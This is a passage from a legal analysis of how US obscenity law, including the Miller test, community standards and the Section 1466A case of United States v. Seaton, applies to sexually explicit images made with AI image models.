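*United States v. Seaton* (2025) is the most recent of these appeals, and its documents show most fully how a jury came to judge the pictures. Eddie Seaton was a patrol officer in Little Rock, Arkansas. His lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), trace the case in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to December 2019, when investigators in North Dakota downloaded CSAM from his home's internet address.

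Officers searched the house on December 30. On Seaton's desktop computer they found three anime images, downloaded twelve days earlier, that showed minors engaged in sexually explicit conduct with an adult. They also found handwritten stories on similar themes on the desk. Seaton admitted that he had written the stories many years before and that he looked for cartoons of this kind, but he denied ever searching for CSAM.

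Examiners then found about 300 CSAM images in the computer's "carved space," the part of a hard drive that holds deleted files until the computer overwrites them. Seaton's lawyers stressed that he had no software that could open the images. They also pointed to a friend, Kevin Hicks, who had been living in a truck in the driveway and using Seaton's internet connection. Hicks, who pleaded guilty to crimes of his own, testified for the government that he had never used the computer and that Seaton had asked him how to search for CSAM.

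Prosecutors charged Seaton with receiving the three anime images, under the main branch of Section 1466A, and with possessing the CSAM. After a four-day trial in May 2023, the jury convicted him of both crimes. In October 2024 the judge sentenced him to a total of 84 months in prison and five years of supervised release.

That total covers both crimes, so it is not the sentence for the three cartoons alone. But the cartoons probably account for much of it, because receiving them carried the five-year minimum, while a first offense of possessing CSAM has no minimum.

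### What the judge told the jury

The judge's instructions to the jury, reprinted in *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026), required the government to prove all three parts of the Miller test beyond a reasonable doubt.

For the first part, the judge defined prurient interest in the usual way, as shameful or morbid, but required it to be "also patently offensive." He told jurors that material is not obscene if it provokes only "normal, healthy sexual desires." The definition is slightly odd because patent offensiveness is supposed to be a separate part of the test. Combining the two did Seaton no obvious harm, since the government had to prove both anyway. It could matter in a closer case, because jurors who think they have already decided offensiveness may not consider it again.

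The instruction on community standards is more important. The judge told jurors to ask what adults in their community generally accept, not what the community "merely tolerates" or what some people think it ought to accept. He also warned them that obscenity is not a matter of individual taste.

The difference between accepting and tolerating helps prosecutors. Many adults tolerate their neighbors watching pornography without approving of it, and under the judge's instruction that tolerance does not count in the defendant's favor. The distinction did not matter in Seaton's trial, because a community that will not accept pictures of child abuse will not tolerate them either. But it could decide a trial over Image A, the explicit picture of an invented adult that its maker sells online. The defense would point to the number of subscribers. The prosecutor could answer that this number shows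 only that people tolerate such pictures or buy them in private.

The judge followed *Pope* and told jurors to ask whether a reasonable person would find value in the material. He also had to explain that the CSAM charge required the minors to be real people, while the charge over the anime images did not.

The jurors answered all these questions about the cartoons during the same trial in which they heard about 300 images of real children. They may have kept the two apart, as jurors are supposed to, but the verdict cannot show how they would have judged the cartoons alone.

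### Seaton's appeals

The Eighth Circuit upheld both convictions in October 2025. Its three-page opinion is unsigned and unpublished, so it does not bind the court in later cases.

Seaton had argued that Section 1466A could not constitutionally apply to cartoons of children who did not exist. This was an as-applied challenge, a claim that a law is unconstitutional on the facts of one case even if it is valid in others. Citing *Buie*, the judges answered that the statute covers only obscene images, which the First Amendment does not protect whether the children are "real or fictional." This follows directly from *Miller*. It also means that someone who received a picture of an invented child can hardly win such a challenge without persuading a court that the picture is not obscene.

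The judges spent little time on that question. They viewed the evidence in the light most favorable to the verdict and asked only whether a reasonable jury could have found the images obscene. They covered prurient interest in one sentence and turned to patent offensiveness in the next, and both sentences relied on the fact that the images showed children in sexual acts with an adult. On value, they said only that the images differed from the books and films Seaton had cited.

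This falls well short of the independent review that Burger presented in *Miller* as a safeguard for free speech. The Supreme Court had conducted such a review in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), a case about a French film for adults. *No Face, No Case*, Jackson's student article on AI-generated child pornography, describes the case in some detail. Ohio argued that the justices should leave the finding of obscenity alone, but they judged the film themselves and reversed the cinema manager's conviction. A full review would almost certainly not have changed the outcome for Seaton, but a short opinion that defers to the jury gives later courts very little help with an image that is harder to judge.

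In December 2025, the full Eighth Circuit refused Seaton's request to rehear the case. He petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2026, in case No. 25-7088. For Hall and Carpenter, the central question is what interest the government has if there is no real or nearly real child in the picture.

One of their arguments is that a cartoon cannot be a minor, because federal law defines a minor as a "person" under eighteen and a person is a human being. They read the provision that the minor need not exist as only sparing prosecutors from having to prove a child's name and date of birth. This reading is strained, because Congress wrote that the minor need not "actually exist," not that nobody need identify the minor, and it listed cartoons and sculptures among the things the statute covers.

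They also argue that Congress was worried about pictures that people could mistake for real abuse, and that nobody could mistake these cartoons. They quote a 2003 Senate report about images "virtually indistinguishable" from real minors. But the passage describes a plan under which defendants could escape conviction by proving that no actual minor was involved. Congress adopted a similar rule in the part of the Act that changed the definition of child pornography. Section 1466A, a different part of the Act, does not require realism or include that defense.

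Even if the Supreme Court accepted the argument about realism, that would not help people who make photorealistic images with AI. Hall and Carpenter distinguish Seaton's cartoons from AI images several times, and they concede that the government may have an interest in prosecuting AI images because viewers may be unable to tell them from photographs. Their client had only drawings, so the concession did not weaken their case. A lawyer for the maker of a photorealistic image would have to argue that the government has no such interest.

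Solicitor General D. John Sauer, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, filed a one-sentence letter on March 27 waiving its right to respond to the petition unless the Court requested a response (Sauer, *Waiver*, 2026). The Court rarely takes a case without first hearing from the other side. The justices were due to consider the petition at their private conference on April 17, and SCOTUSgate's *Recent Activity* (2026), a log of the Court's docket, still listed it as pending in mid-April. A refusal to hear the case would leave Seaton's convictions in place but would not mean that the justices agreed with the Eighth Circuit.

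### If every jury convicts

The Eighth Circuit treated the obscenity requirement as what makes Section 1466A constitutional. The best argument in Hall and Carpenter's petition is that this requirement protects nobody in practice, because almost everyone who sees a picture of a child in a sexual act will find it offensive. If so, prosecutors can again charge people over the virtual images that the Court protected in *Free Speech Coalition*, this time under obscenity law. Hall and Carpenter cite a 2002 letter to a senator from an official of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for the claim that most judges and juries would find the vast majority of child pornography obscene.

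They also complain that obscenity is hopelessly subjective, which is hard to reconcile with this point. A test that gives the same answer nearly every time is predictable, at least for this kind of picture. Someone who collects explicit cartoons of children can guess what a jury in any state would think of the cartoons. A test based on community standards should also produce near-universal agreement when a community really does agree.

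The claim that the Court's protection is now empty has more merit, but it is overstated. The Miller test still protects the acclaimed film in Kennedy's example, because a jury would have to judge it as a whole. A stand-alone explicit picture with no story around it has lost its protection in practice, and much of what people generate with image models takes that form.

However, verdicts that never vary are poor evidence of how well the test works. The convictions of Whorley and Seaton show that a picture can be obscene even if nobody posed for it and it looks nothing like a photograph, and that jurors can apply the test's wording to such a picture and reach a verdict. They do not show whether jurors would distinguish an obscene picture of an invented adult from a merely explicit one, because the depiction of children decided both cases. The Eighth Circuit's two sentences on prurience and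 offensiveness rely entirely on that depiction.

Case selection adds to the problem. Prosecutors decide which pictures to charge and have good reason to pick the worst. Defendants who expect to lose plead guilty, as Handley did, so no jury considers the pictures.

### Invented adults

Juries have occasionally judged drawings that were not meant to depict children. In Dallas, an undercover police officer bought a translated Japanese comic from the adults-only section of a comic shop, and prosecutors charged the manager, Jesus Castillo, with promoting obscenity. The charge did not depend on the comic depicting a minor, and the customer was an adult. Defense experts testified that the comic had artistic merit, but the jury convicted Castillo, and a state appeals court upheld the conviction in *Castillo v. State* (2002). The judge suspended his jail sentence.

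*Castillo* is a better guide to Image A than any of the Section 1466A cases because it concerned a sale to a willing adult and involved no CSAM. It shows that a jury can find a picture obscene when the performers are imaginary and nobody claims that it depicts a child. But it is one misdemeanor case from one Texas county, more than twenty years old, about a comic that included monsters. A jury today might have a very different view of a photorealistic picture that looks like millions of lawful ones.

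As of December 2026, no reported decision appears to address whether an AI-generated image of an invented adult is obscene. Someone may have faced such a charge, since guilty pleas and minor state cases can leave no published opinion. *Anderegg* does not answer the question, because it concerned images of minors and reached the Seventh Circuit before any jury had judged them.

The absence is easy to explain. A prosecutor who charged the maker of Image A would have to persuade jurors that the picture is worse than the ordinary pornography some of them watch, and could not point to anyone who was hurt in making it. If the picture shows a recognizable real adult, it is easier to bring a case under the laws on consent. Prosecutors have also mostly stopped charging companies that film real performers, so they have little reason to start charging people who make sexual images without performers.

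The absence therefore reflects prosecutors' priorities much more than the law, and it does not mean that courts consider such images protected. A maker who relies on it is counting on every federal and state prosecutor whose district the picture reaches to keep choosing not to prosecute.

A picture of an invented adult may be most likely to reach a jury through a dispute about age. Hall and Carpenter asked how anyone can assign an age to cartoon characters, who may be aliens or young-looking adults. That was a weak defense for Seaton, because the Eighth Circuit readily saw young boys in the pictures, but the question is a serious problem for image models. A studio that films a young-looking performer can prove the performer's age with a birth certificate, but the maker of Image A can offer only the prompt, the caption and the look of the picture, because the person in it does not exist.

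If a jury decided that she was seventeen, Section 1466A would apply, with its five-year minimum sentence for receiving the picture. The jury would still have to find the picture obscene, but the record of the past two decades suggests that it would do so once it had decided the picture showed a minor.

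## Which community's standards apply to an image made by a model?

Image A, the explicit picture sold to subscribers in every state, has no obvious home community. A jury would have to decide whether it is prurient and patently offensive by community standards, but the Supreme Court has never settled whose standards apply to a picture sold online. In practice, which community's standards apply depends largely on where prosecutors bring the case.

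### Why there is no national standard

In *Miller*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to require a national standard, partly because Chief Justice Burger thought the country too diverse for one. He wrote that requiring states to present evidence of one would be "an exercise in futility," and that it was unrealistic to make people in Maine or Mississippi accept public depictions of conduct that people tolerate in Las Vegas or New York.

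The best argument against local standards came from Justice Brennan, who wrote in *Jacobellis* that they would frighten sellers away from some places altogether, because nobody wants to risk a conviction to find out what a town will accept. Burger replied in a footnote that a national standard would suppress speech too, because a picture that failed it would become unavailable even in cities that had no objection to it. His reply is fair if a seller can supply Las Vegas without also supplying Mississippi, as a brochure mailer could by choosing the addresses.

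*Miller* left open how large a community has to be. The U.S. Supreme Court took up the question in *Hamling v. United States* (1974). The jury had convicted the defendants for mailing a brochure that advertised an illustrated edition of the federal commission's 1970 report on pornography, but could not agree about the book itself. The trial took place before *Miller*, and the judge had told jurors to apply "standards generally held throughout this country."

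The Court rejected the defendants' arguments that this instruction was now wrong and that the Constitution required national standards after all. It explained that a juror draws on what he knows of the average person in "the community or vicinage from which he comes," as he draws on his own experience to decide what a reasonable person would do. *Miller* had not required judges to define some smaller area to replace the nation. The judge's references to the whole nation were too broad, but they probably had not affected the verdict, so the convictions stood. The Court also accepted that a distributor might face different standards in different federal districts, since distributors already faced different state laws.

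State judges have the same freedom. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Georgia's highest court that judges need not tell jurors to apply the standards of a statewide community. *Miller* had allowed that instruction without requiring it.

### What a jury may not do

*Jenkins* also shows that the Supreme Court can overrule a local jury's finding of obscenity. A jury had convicted a cinema manager for showing the Hollywood film *Carnal Knowledge*, and the Court overturned the conviction. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Jenkins v. Georgia*, states have great latitude in defining the community, but nudity and sexual themes alone do not make a film obscene.

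The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. United States* (1977) gives the fullest account of these limits, and its facts make it a useful precedent for online sales. In 1974, when Iowa had no law against distributing obscene material to adults, Jerry Lee Smith mailed sexually explicit magazines and films from Des Moines to two small towns in the state. Postal inspectors had ordered them under false names. A federal jury convicted him on seven counts, and the judge sentenced him to three years, suspending all but three months.

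Smith argued that Iowa's legislature had already declared what Iowans accept. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, replied that a legislature cannot fix community standards, just as it cannot fix the meaning of "reasonable." He also doubted that the legislature's silence meant approval, because Iowa might have had other priorities for its prosecutors or its legislators might have failed to agree on a bill. Jurors could treat the state's law as evidence of local attitudes and give it whatever weight they liked.

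Blackmun pointed to two restraints on the jury besides the limits in the Miller test itself. Jurors must consider the whole community rather than their own reactions or those of an especially sensitive or callous minority, and appeal judges can check whether the evidence was sufficient.

None of these restraints concerns where the trial takes place. According to Blackmun, a state may choose the area jurors come from. He did not decide whether Congress could require a national standard by statute, and Congress has not required one.

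Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that the mailing had offended nobody and broken no Iowa law. The pictures became criminal because jurors thought other people would find them offensive. A prosecution over Image A would rest on the same kind of judgment, since every subscriber asked to see it.

### The internet divides the justices

In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), a company that sold sexual telephone recordings across the country complained that it had to meet the standards of the least tolerant community. The Supreme Court told it to tailor its messages to the places it chose to serve. Website operators in the 1990s had no comparable way to choose which places they served.

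Congress nevertheless relied on community standards in the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which restricted commercial web pages that were "harmful to minors." A federal appeals court struck the law down solely because of that reliance. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), eight justices voted to set aside the appeals court's decision, but they disagreed on why.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two others on this point, thought varying standards were no more of a problem online than in the mail. He said a publisher who wanted only certain communities to judge its material could use a medium that reached only those communities. Justice O'Connor thought this might be far too much to ask of people who could not control where their audience was, and she favored a national standard for internet obscenity. Justice Stephen Breyer also favored one, warning that local standards would provide "the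 most puritan of communities with a heckler's Internet veto."

Justice Kennedy, writing for the remaining three, agreed that variation burdened online speech. But he wanted to know how much speech the law covered and how much standards differed before deciding whether the burden was too great. He also doubted that a national standard would help, because jurors in different places would apply it differently. Stevens, the only dissenter, shared this doubt.

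Lower courts therefore had a result but no reasoning that five justices shared, and two federal appeals courts drew opposite conclusions from it.

### Kilbride and Little

Jeffrey Kilbride and James Schaffer sent bulk email advertising pornography websites, eventually through a company in Mauritius and servers in the Netherlands. Prosecutors in Arizona charged them over two explicit images in the emails, among other things, and a jury convicted them. They argued on appeal that the jury should have applied a national standard, because the sender of an email cannot know where someone will open it.

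In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), Judge Betty Fletcher agreed. When no rationale has the support of five justices, lower courts follow the narrowest position taken by the justices who agreed with the result. Fletcher found it in the distinction that O'Connor and Breyer had drawn. Five of the eight justices in the majority had serious doubts about local standards on the internet, and five thought a national standard was, or was likely to be, acceptable. The convictions still stood, because the defendants had not raised the point at trial and the law had been too unsettled for the trial judge's mistake to be obvious.

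Fletcher's count is ingenious, but it combines two different groups of five justices. Kennedy and the two justices who joined him doubted local standards, while Thomas and the two who joined him tolerated national ones. Only O'Connor and Breyer, who were in both groups, wanted a national standard.

The other case concerned Paul Little, a Los Angeles pornographer. His websites were hosted on a company's servers in Tampa, Florida, and a postal inspector ordered five DVDs to a post office box there. A Tampa jury convicted him and his company over the DVDs and five online trailers, and the judge sentenced him to 46 months. Everyone involved in making the films was apparently a consenting adult. Hilden (2010), in *Should the Obscenity Standard for Internet Speech Be National, or Local?*, knew of no allegation otherwise. So the government's case against Little was entirely about what the pictures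 showed, as any case against the maker of Image A would be.

In Paul Little's case, the trial judge ruled that the standards of either the sending or the receiving community could apply, according to a passage reprinted by the law blog CYB3RCRIM3 (2008). Little asked for a national or internet-wide standard instead. In *USA v. Paul F. Little* (2010), the Eleventh Circuit declined to follow *Kilbride*. It treated the justices' support for a national standard as dicta, meaning remarks not needed to decide the case, and approved an instruction to apply the standards of central Florida.

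The Eleventh Circuit probably has the better reading of the precedents, since *Ashcroft* decided only that community standards did not by themselves make one statute too broad. But its judges had no answer to O'Connor's worry. They acknowledged in a footnote that *Miller* protected people in Las Vegas from Mississippi's standards as much as the reverse, and blamed the difficulty partly on the 1973 Court's inability to foresee the internet, but they still applied the local rule. The law professor Eric Goldman instead favored the Ninth Circuit's result in his blog post *Internet Obscenity Conviction Requires Assessment of National Community Standards* (2009). He thought it was the only logical one for a medium with no clear geography, whether or not the court had read *Ashcroft* correctly.

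Neither side has prevailed. The *Little* opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy called that odd for a detailed ruling that rejected the only other appellate decision on the subject, and noted that the two circuits' precedents technically did not conflict. The government could not take *Kilbride* to the Supreme Court because it had won. According to Fordham IPLJ's *The Internet, Obscenity and Community Standards* (2011), a federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., sided with the Eleventh Circuit seventeen days after *Little*.

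In *United States v. Maldonado* (2012), another unpublished Ninth Circuit case, Ralph Maldonado had sent obscene material over the internet to someone he believed was a young girl. The trial judge told jurors to apply the standards of their own part of California, where he had sent it from. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, partly because the jury had reached its verdict two months before *Kilbride*. The court added that nothing in *Ashcroft* restricts jurors to the receiving community's standards, and that this material was obscene by the standards of any community.

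The choice of community did not change the outcome of *Hamling*, *Kilbride*, *Little* or *Maldonado*. It matters most for material that some places accept and others do not, and Image A might be such material.

### Where an AI image could go on trial

Under a general federal rule, prosecutors can bring a case about material in interstate commerce in any district that it moved from, through or into. Jurors then bring their own community's standards with them. For a picture from an image model, there are several possible places:

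- The place where the maker typed the prompt. Federal law covers producing obscene material with intent to distribute it, so the offense could begin there.
- The data center where the model ran, or where the website stored the file.
- Any place where a subscriber received the picture.
- Any place where an investigator with a false name chose to order a copy.

The maker of Image A controls only the first of these. A hosted service may send a request to whichever data center has spare capacity, and the user usually doesn't know which one. *Little* suggests that the data center's location could matter, since the servers in Tampa belonged to a hosting company and were one of the reasons the case had a connection to Florida. Yet people who live near a data center have less stake in Image A than almost anyone, because they don't see the files that pass through it. Burger was concerned that the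 people of Maine and Mississippi should not have to accept public displays, and files in a data center are not on public display.

The subscriber's community has a better claim to have its standards applied. If someone in a small Alabama town subscribes, the picture has at least arrived there, and Burger thought such pictures could affect the town. But the government does not have to wait for a real subscriber. The inspectors in *Smith* and *Little* placed the orders themselves, and nothing in either decision would stop an investigator from doing the same with Image A in the least tolerant district. The post on The Volokh Conspiracy observed that a local standard allows this.

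*Kilbride* gives an image maker in California little protection. Its national standard binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit's western states, and prosecutors can file somewhere else. Even inside the circuit, the jurors would be local people estimating what the nation thinks, the weakness Kennedy and Stevens identified.

Online sellers can limit where their images go much more easily than they could in 2002. Websites routinely estimate a visitor's location, and some pornography sites have blocked whole states instead of complying with their age-check laws. A subscription business also knows its customers' billing addresses. The maker of Image A could therefore decline to sell in certain states, much as the telephone company in *Sable* could choose its audience, and this weakens O'Connor's main reason for a national standard. But these controls are imprecise. Customers can disguise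 their location, and a state is much bigger than the area that jurors come from, so a seller trying to avoid one strict rural county would have to give up all of that state's cities too.

All of this assumes that standards differ from place to place. An expert for the defendants in *Hamling* testified that adult bookstores sold essentially the same kinds of material in every city he had visited. If that is also true of what people watch online, a jury in Tampa and a jury in Seattle might well agree about Image A. Kennedy was right in *Ashcroft* to ask for evidence about the size of the difference, but neither the *Kilbride* nor the *Little* opinion contains any.

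### Does a picture that never leaves the house have a community?

Image C shows the same scene, but its maker generated it on a home computer and kept it there. No server sent the file and nobody received it, so if any community's standards apply, they are those of the maker's area.

Community standards apply even to a picture that nobody in the community has seen, because jurors judge whether the work itself exceeds what the community accepts. A jury in the maker's county should reach the same conclusion about the content of Image C as about Image A.

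Burger let communities apply different standards so that residents would not have to put up with public depictions they found intolerable. That reason for local standards does not apply to a picture in a private folder, which imposes nothing on them. Many adults may well also accept a neighbor making such a picture in private but not selling it. Blackmun accepted in *Smith* that a state might see sales over the counter differently from deliveries to a home. But a jury applying the Miller test cannot take that distinction into account, because the first two parts concern only the material.

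The protection for Image C therefore has to come from a different rule, the *Stanley* right to possess obscene material at home. *Smith* confirmed that this right does not include a right to receive or transport the same material. Had the maker of Image C typed the same prompt into a hosted service, the picture would have traveled over the internet, possibly from another state, which would have given prosecutors an interstate shipment and perhaps a second community to choose from.

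### How jurors find out what the community accepts

Usually nobody tells jurors what their community's standards are. *Hamling* allows them to rely on their own knowledge, and in *Smith* the prosecution offered no evidence of obscenity except the magazines and films themselves. Judges may also limit what defense lawyers ask prospective jurors about those standards. The defendant in *Smith* wanted to ask whether they knew the standards and how they had learned them, but the trial judge refused. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal and suggested asking how long a juror had lived in the area.

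A judge may still find that the government has not proved its case. In *United States v. Various Articles of Obscene Merchandise*, a 1983 civil case about seized material, a federal appeals court said that hard-core pictures can prove what they contain but provide no information about the community that has to judge them. A judge or jury may decide that even hard-core material does not offend the average person there, which is the best hope for the maker of Image A in a big city.

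Either side may offer evidence of community standards, most commonly comparable material. Smith's lawyers showed the jury items from adult bookstores in Des Moines and Davenport. In *Kilbride* the defense called a private investigator who had bought DVDs with similar images around Phoenix. Neither jury was persuaded. The defense could easily use the same tactic for Image A, since a photorealistic picture of an invented adult may look much like photographs that local people already buy.

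A prosecutor can discount such evidence by using the distinction the judge gave Seaton's jury between accepting and tolerating. The *Kilbride* jury heard nearly the same instruction. But Blackmun described the jurors' task in *Smith* as understanding "the tolerance of the average person in their community," and Burger also wrote of what people found "tolerable" in Las Vegas. A defense lawyer could reasonably ask for an instruction in those words, which would make evidence of a thriving local market much more useful.

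Prosecutors have used complaints as evidence of community standards. In *Kilbride* they called eight people who had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the emails, and presented evidence of more than 662,000 complaints from around the country. This was weak evidence about the images, because some of the witnesses did not remember receiving the two pictures at issue, and many people who resent unsolicited pornography would not mind a willing adult buying it. Image A should produce very few complaints, because its viewers subscribed.

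Judges have treated surveys of community standards unevenly. In *Miller*, the Supreme Court approved the testimony of the prosecution's expert, a police officer who had conducted a statewide survey and had testified 26 times in the previous year. In *Hamling*, the trial judge excluded a defense witness who had surveyed attitudes in San Diego, where the trial took place. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion, stressing that trial judges have broad discretion over expert evidence.

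Another weakness of telephone surveys is that people must judge pictures they haven't seen. The psychologists Daniel Linz and Edward Donnerstein and their colleagues tried to fix this in *Estimating Community Standards* (1991), a study connected with an obscenity prosecution in North Carolina. They recruited local adults, showed them the sort of material that jurors would see, and asked them questions based on the legal test. Most did not think the material was prurient or beyond what the community tolerated. In *Discrepancies between the Legal Code and Community Standards for Sex and Violence* (1995), the researchers found that participants were more tolerant of explicit sex than obscenity law supposes, and less tolerant of violence, which the law mostly leaves alone.

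This design is much closer to what a jury does than an ordinary poll is, and someone could repeat it with synthetic images at little expense. Its main flaw is that people who agree to watch explicit films for a study are probably more relaxed about them than people who refuse, and jurors can't refuse as easily. The same method could measure a community's view of Image A, but the study's results can't establish that view because they are three decades old and concern films with real performers.

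Search data avoid the problem of volunteers because people do not know that anyone is studying them. In 2008 Lawrence Walters, a lawyer defending the operator of a pornography website in Pensacola, Florida, planned to show jurors Google Trends figures to persuade them that their neighbors' private interests differed from their public ones. According to *The New York Times* that June, people in Pensacola searched for a term for group sex more often than for "apple pie" or "watermelon." The case ended in a plea deal, so no jury heard the argument.

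The comparison is clever but proves less than it seems to. People have little reason to search for watermelon, and a few enthusiasts can produce many searches. Above all, many people search for things they would be ashamed to defend. The *Miller* test applies a shared standard, and Walters's opponent could have argued that this shame is evidence of one.

Companies that host the models could provide equivalent data for AI images by counting explicit requests in each area, but nobody could count the pictures that people make on their own computers.

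Polls about AI and sex may mislead a jury for a different reason. Many ask about deepfakes of real people, and a respondent who wants to ban those is probably thinking about consent, so the answer is little help in judging a picture of an invented person. Asking whether synthetic pornography should be legal does not solve the problem either, because a community can leave material unregulated and still disapprove of it, or regulate material it accepts, as the majority recognized in *Smith*. A useful poll would describe a fully synthetic image of an adult, state that nobody posed for it and that only willing adults will see it, and then ask what the respondent's community accepts.

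### Can there be standards for something new?

Someone charged over Image A might argue that no such standards exist yet. Explicit image models have been widely available only since about 2022, and most people use them alone, so a jury that claimed to find an established community view would be inventing one.

Prosecutors would reply that juries have faced this problem before. Hard-core feature films had been playing in ordinary cinemas for only a few years when the Court decided *Paris Adult Theatre*, and videocassettes brought them into homes soon afterward. Jurors judged both before a tradition had formed. The test also applies contemporary standards, which need not be settled. The trial judge in *Hamling* told jurors to look for "the present critical point in the compromise between candor and shame," a phrase from a 1913 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. The Eleventh Circuit held in *Little*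 that the test stays the same whatever the medium.

This reply is convincing for most of what Image A shows. Film and video changed how people saw explicit sex, but the conduct was familiar, and jurors had some idea of what their neighbors thought of it. A photorealistic model mostly imitates that material. If the average person in Tampa finds a certain act patently offensive in a photograph, a juror can reasonably start from that judgment when considering a generated image.

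It is less convincing where the absence of a performer affects people's reactions. Some adults object to pornography mainly because they worry about the people in it, and they might accept a synthetic picture that they would condemn as a photograph. Others might find it worse, because a machine can produce endless variations to suit one person's fantasies. Jurors have no experience to help them judge how common either reaction is. Films and videos were also public enough to give people some sense of local opinion. Residents knew about an adult cinema in their town and argued about it at council meetings, but someone could generate pictures for years without anyone else in town forming an opinion about them.

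The comparison is weakest for scenes that no performer could act out. Photographs provide no comparable material for these scenes, though drawings sometimes do. A jury may still convict, as one did in *Castillo* over a comic with monsters.

The government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the picture violates community standards, so a juror who does not know what the community thinks of such pictures should vote to acquit. But *Hamling* does not require prosecutors to present evidence of those standards, and a juror who finds Image A disgusting may well assume that the rest of the community would too.

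## When is a generated image prurient and patently offensive?

Jurors must know what counts as the work before they can apply any community's standards to it. This was obvious with a mailed brochure. But someone using an image model can generate three hundred pictures in an evening from one prompt by varying the starting noise, then keep one and post it on a web page among pictures by strangers. The work could be that one picture, the whole batch, the prompt together with its output, or the page.

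The choice barely affects Image A, the explicit picture that its maker sells to subscribers, but it probably decides the case for Image B, which an artist shows in a gallery as part of a series.

### One picture or three hundred?

Jurors must consider both prurient appeal and serious value in the work "taken as a whole," a rule that dates from *Roth*. *Judicial Erosion of Protection* (Calvert, 2010) reviews how judges have applied it. The Fifth Circuit held in 1980 that a magazine issue, including its articles, photographs and letters, is one work. The Eleventh Circuit considered a music album's lyrics and music together. Supreme Court justices watch the whole film before they decide whether it is obscene.

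Lawrence Walters, the defense lawyer in the Pensacola case, looked back on such cases as simple. In *The Whole Truth*, Walters (2008) thought digital media had made the rule much harder to apply, because anyone with basic software can cut up and rearrange a film.

In all of these cases, a publisher had assembled something and offered it as one item. Judge Lancaster based his approach on this in 2009, when the Extreme Associates case was back in his court. He identified the whole by looking at how the author had "created, packaged, and presented" the material to its intended audience.

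Lancaster's approach works fairly well for image models. Variants that the maker discards reach no audience, so they are not part of the published work. If the maker sells all three hundred as a single download, the download resembles an issue of a magazine. A prompt belongs to the work if the maker displays it beside the picture, but not if it stays in a log on the maker's computer. The approach is harder to apply to the page of strangers' uploads, because software put it together, perhaps differently for each visitor. Jurors therefore have no author's arrangement to consider, and the single picture is the natural unit.

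No majority of the Supreme Court has decided what counts as the whole work online. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, Justice Kennedy asked whether it was one image, a web page, an entire site or a set of linked sites. When the case returned to the Third Circuit, the judges read the Child Online Protection Act as requiring each image to be judged on its own, and gave this as one reason for keeping the law blocked (*American Civil Liberties Union v. Ashcroft*, 2003). They pointed out that a sexual image might have no prurient appeal within a collection of Renaissance art.

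Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia faced a similar argument in *United States v. Stagliano* (2010). Prosecutors had charged the pornography producer John Stagliano over two films on DVD and a free trailer on his website. Stagliano's lawyers argued that federal obscenity statutes, which list items such as a "picture" or an "image," would let jurors judge each item out of context. Leon replied that the Miller test already forbids this, and he interpreted the statutes to require jurors to judge every item in the context of the surrounding work. He relied on *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972), in which the Supreme Court protected pictures in a newspaper because they were rationally related to a protected article.

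Context matters, but it is unclear how much of a website counts as context. Judges have also been inconsistent about enforcing the requirement that jurors see the whole work. Calvert criticizes two federal courts for weakening it by letting prosecutors show jurors only portions of films. In *Reason* magazine, after the Stagliano case ended in the defendants' favor, Abowitz (2010) accused Leon of trying to loosen the requirement. A prosecutor could similarly show jurors Image B without the artist's text.

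The unit also affects how many counts a maker can face. In a Florida case, according to the defense's *Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus*, a judge looked at 100 images from one website in October 2005 and found probable cause that each was obscene on its own. Prosecutors then filed 301 obscenity counts. Someone who posts 300 variants as separate files could face a similar number of counts, while someone who sells them as one collection has a good argument that they are a single work.

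Makers cannot escape an obscenity finding by padding the collection with other material. Courts recognize what Calvert calls the "sham exception" to the rule. One court held that enclosing a political letter did not save a mailing of obscene pictures. Another remarked that an obscene picture of a Roman orgy would be no less obscene beside an account of a Sunday school picnic. Image models make padding almost free, but the seller of Image A would gain little by adding two hundred landscapes to each subscriber's feed, because jurors would still see a product that exists to show sex.

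Image B on its own is just an explicit picture. In the gallery, the work as a whole includes the rest of the series, the displayed prompts and the written text, and its subject is how a model learns to depict bodies. The text must relate to the pictures, as the article did in *Kois*, and here it does. If a visitor photographs Image B and posts it alone, that post is a new publication, which jurors would judge without the rest of the exhibition. The post would not make the artist's exhibition obscene.

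### Ordinary desire and shameful interest

In *Brockett v. Spokane Arcades* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished ordinary sexual desire from the shameful or morbid kind. A Washington statute had defined "prurient" as "that which incites lasciviousness or lust." The Ninth Circuit thought "lust" now included healthy desire and struck down the whole statute. The Supreme Court agreed that material is not obscene if it provokes only normal sexual desires, but thought the Ninth Circuit should have struck down the statute only to the extent that "lust" covered such desires.

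The state had argued that the broad definition did no harm, because prosecutors still had to prove patent offensiveness and a lack of serious value. The Court was not confident of that. The First Amendment protects a publication that mostly arouses ordinary desire, even though it might include one isolated example of the conduct on the state's list and have no particular merit. The prurience requirement therefore gives a defendant separate protection, which matters a great deal to the maker of Image A, who is unlikely to claim that the picture has serious value.

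Jurors have very little to help them tell the two kinds of desire apart. Under *Roth*, they were to look for the work's dominant theme, which is useful for a novel or a feature film. The Texas Law Review note *Do You Know It When You See It?* describes how judges and juries applied this test to the 1972 pornographic film *Deep Throat*. The First Circuit found the film obscene largely because sexual acts dominated it "in depiction and running time," and the court could not imagine what other interest it might appeal to. A jury in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, found the same film not obscene in 1975.

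Measuring how much of a film's running time is devoted to sex shows whether the film is about sex, but not whether the interest it arouses is shameful. The measure is even less useful for a still picture, which has no plot and often shows only sex. If being mostly about sex were enough, every explicit still would be prurient, contrary to *Brockett*. Jurors would have to rely on their own sense of what is shameful, helped by evidence of whom the picture is for and how it is sold.

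### The audience and the advertising

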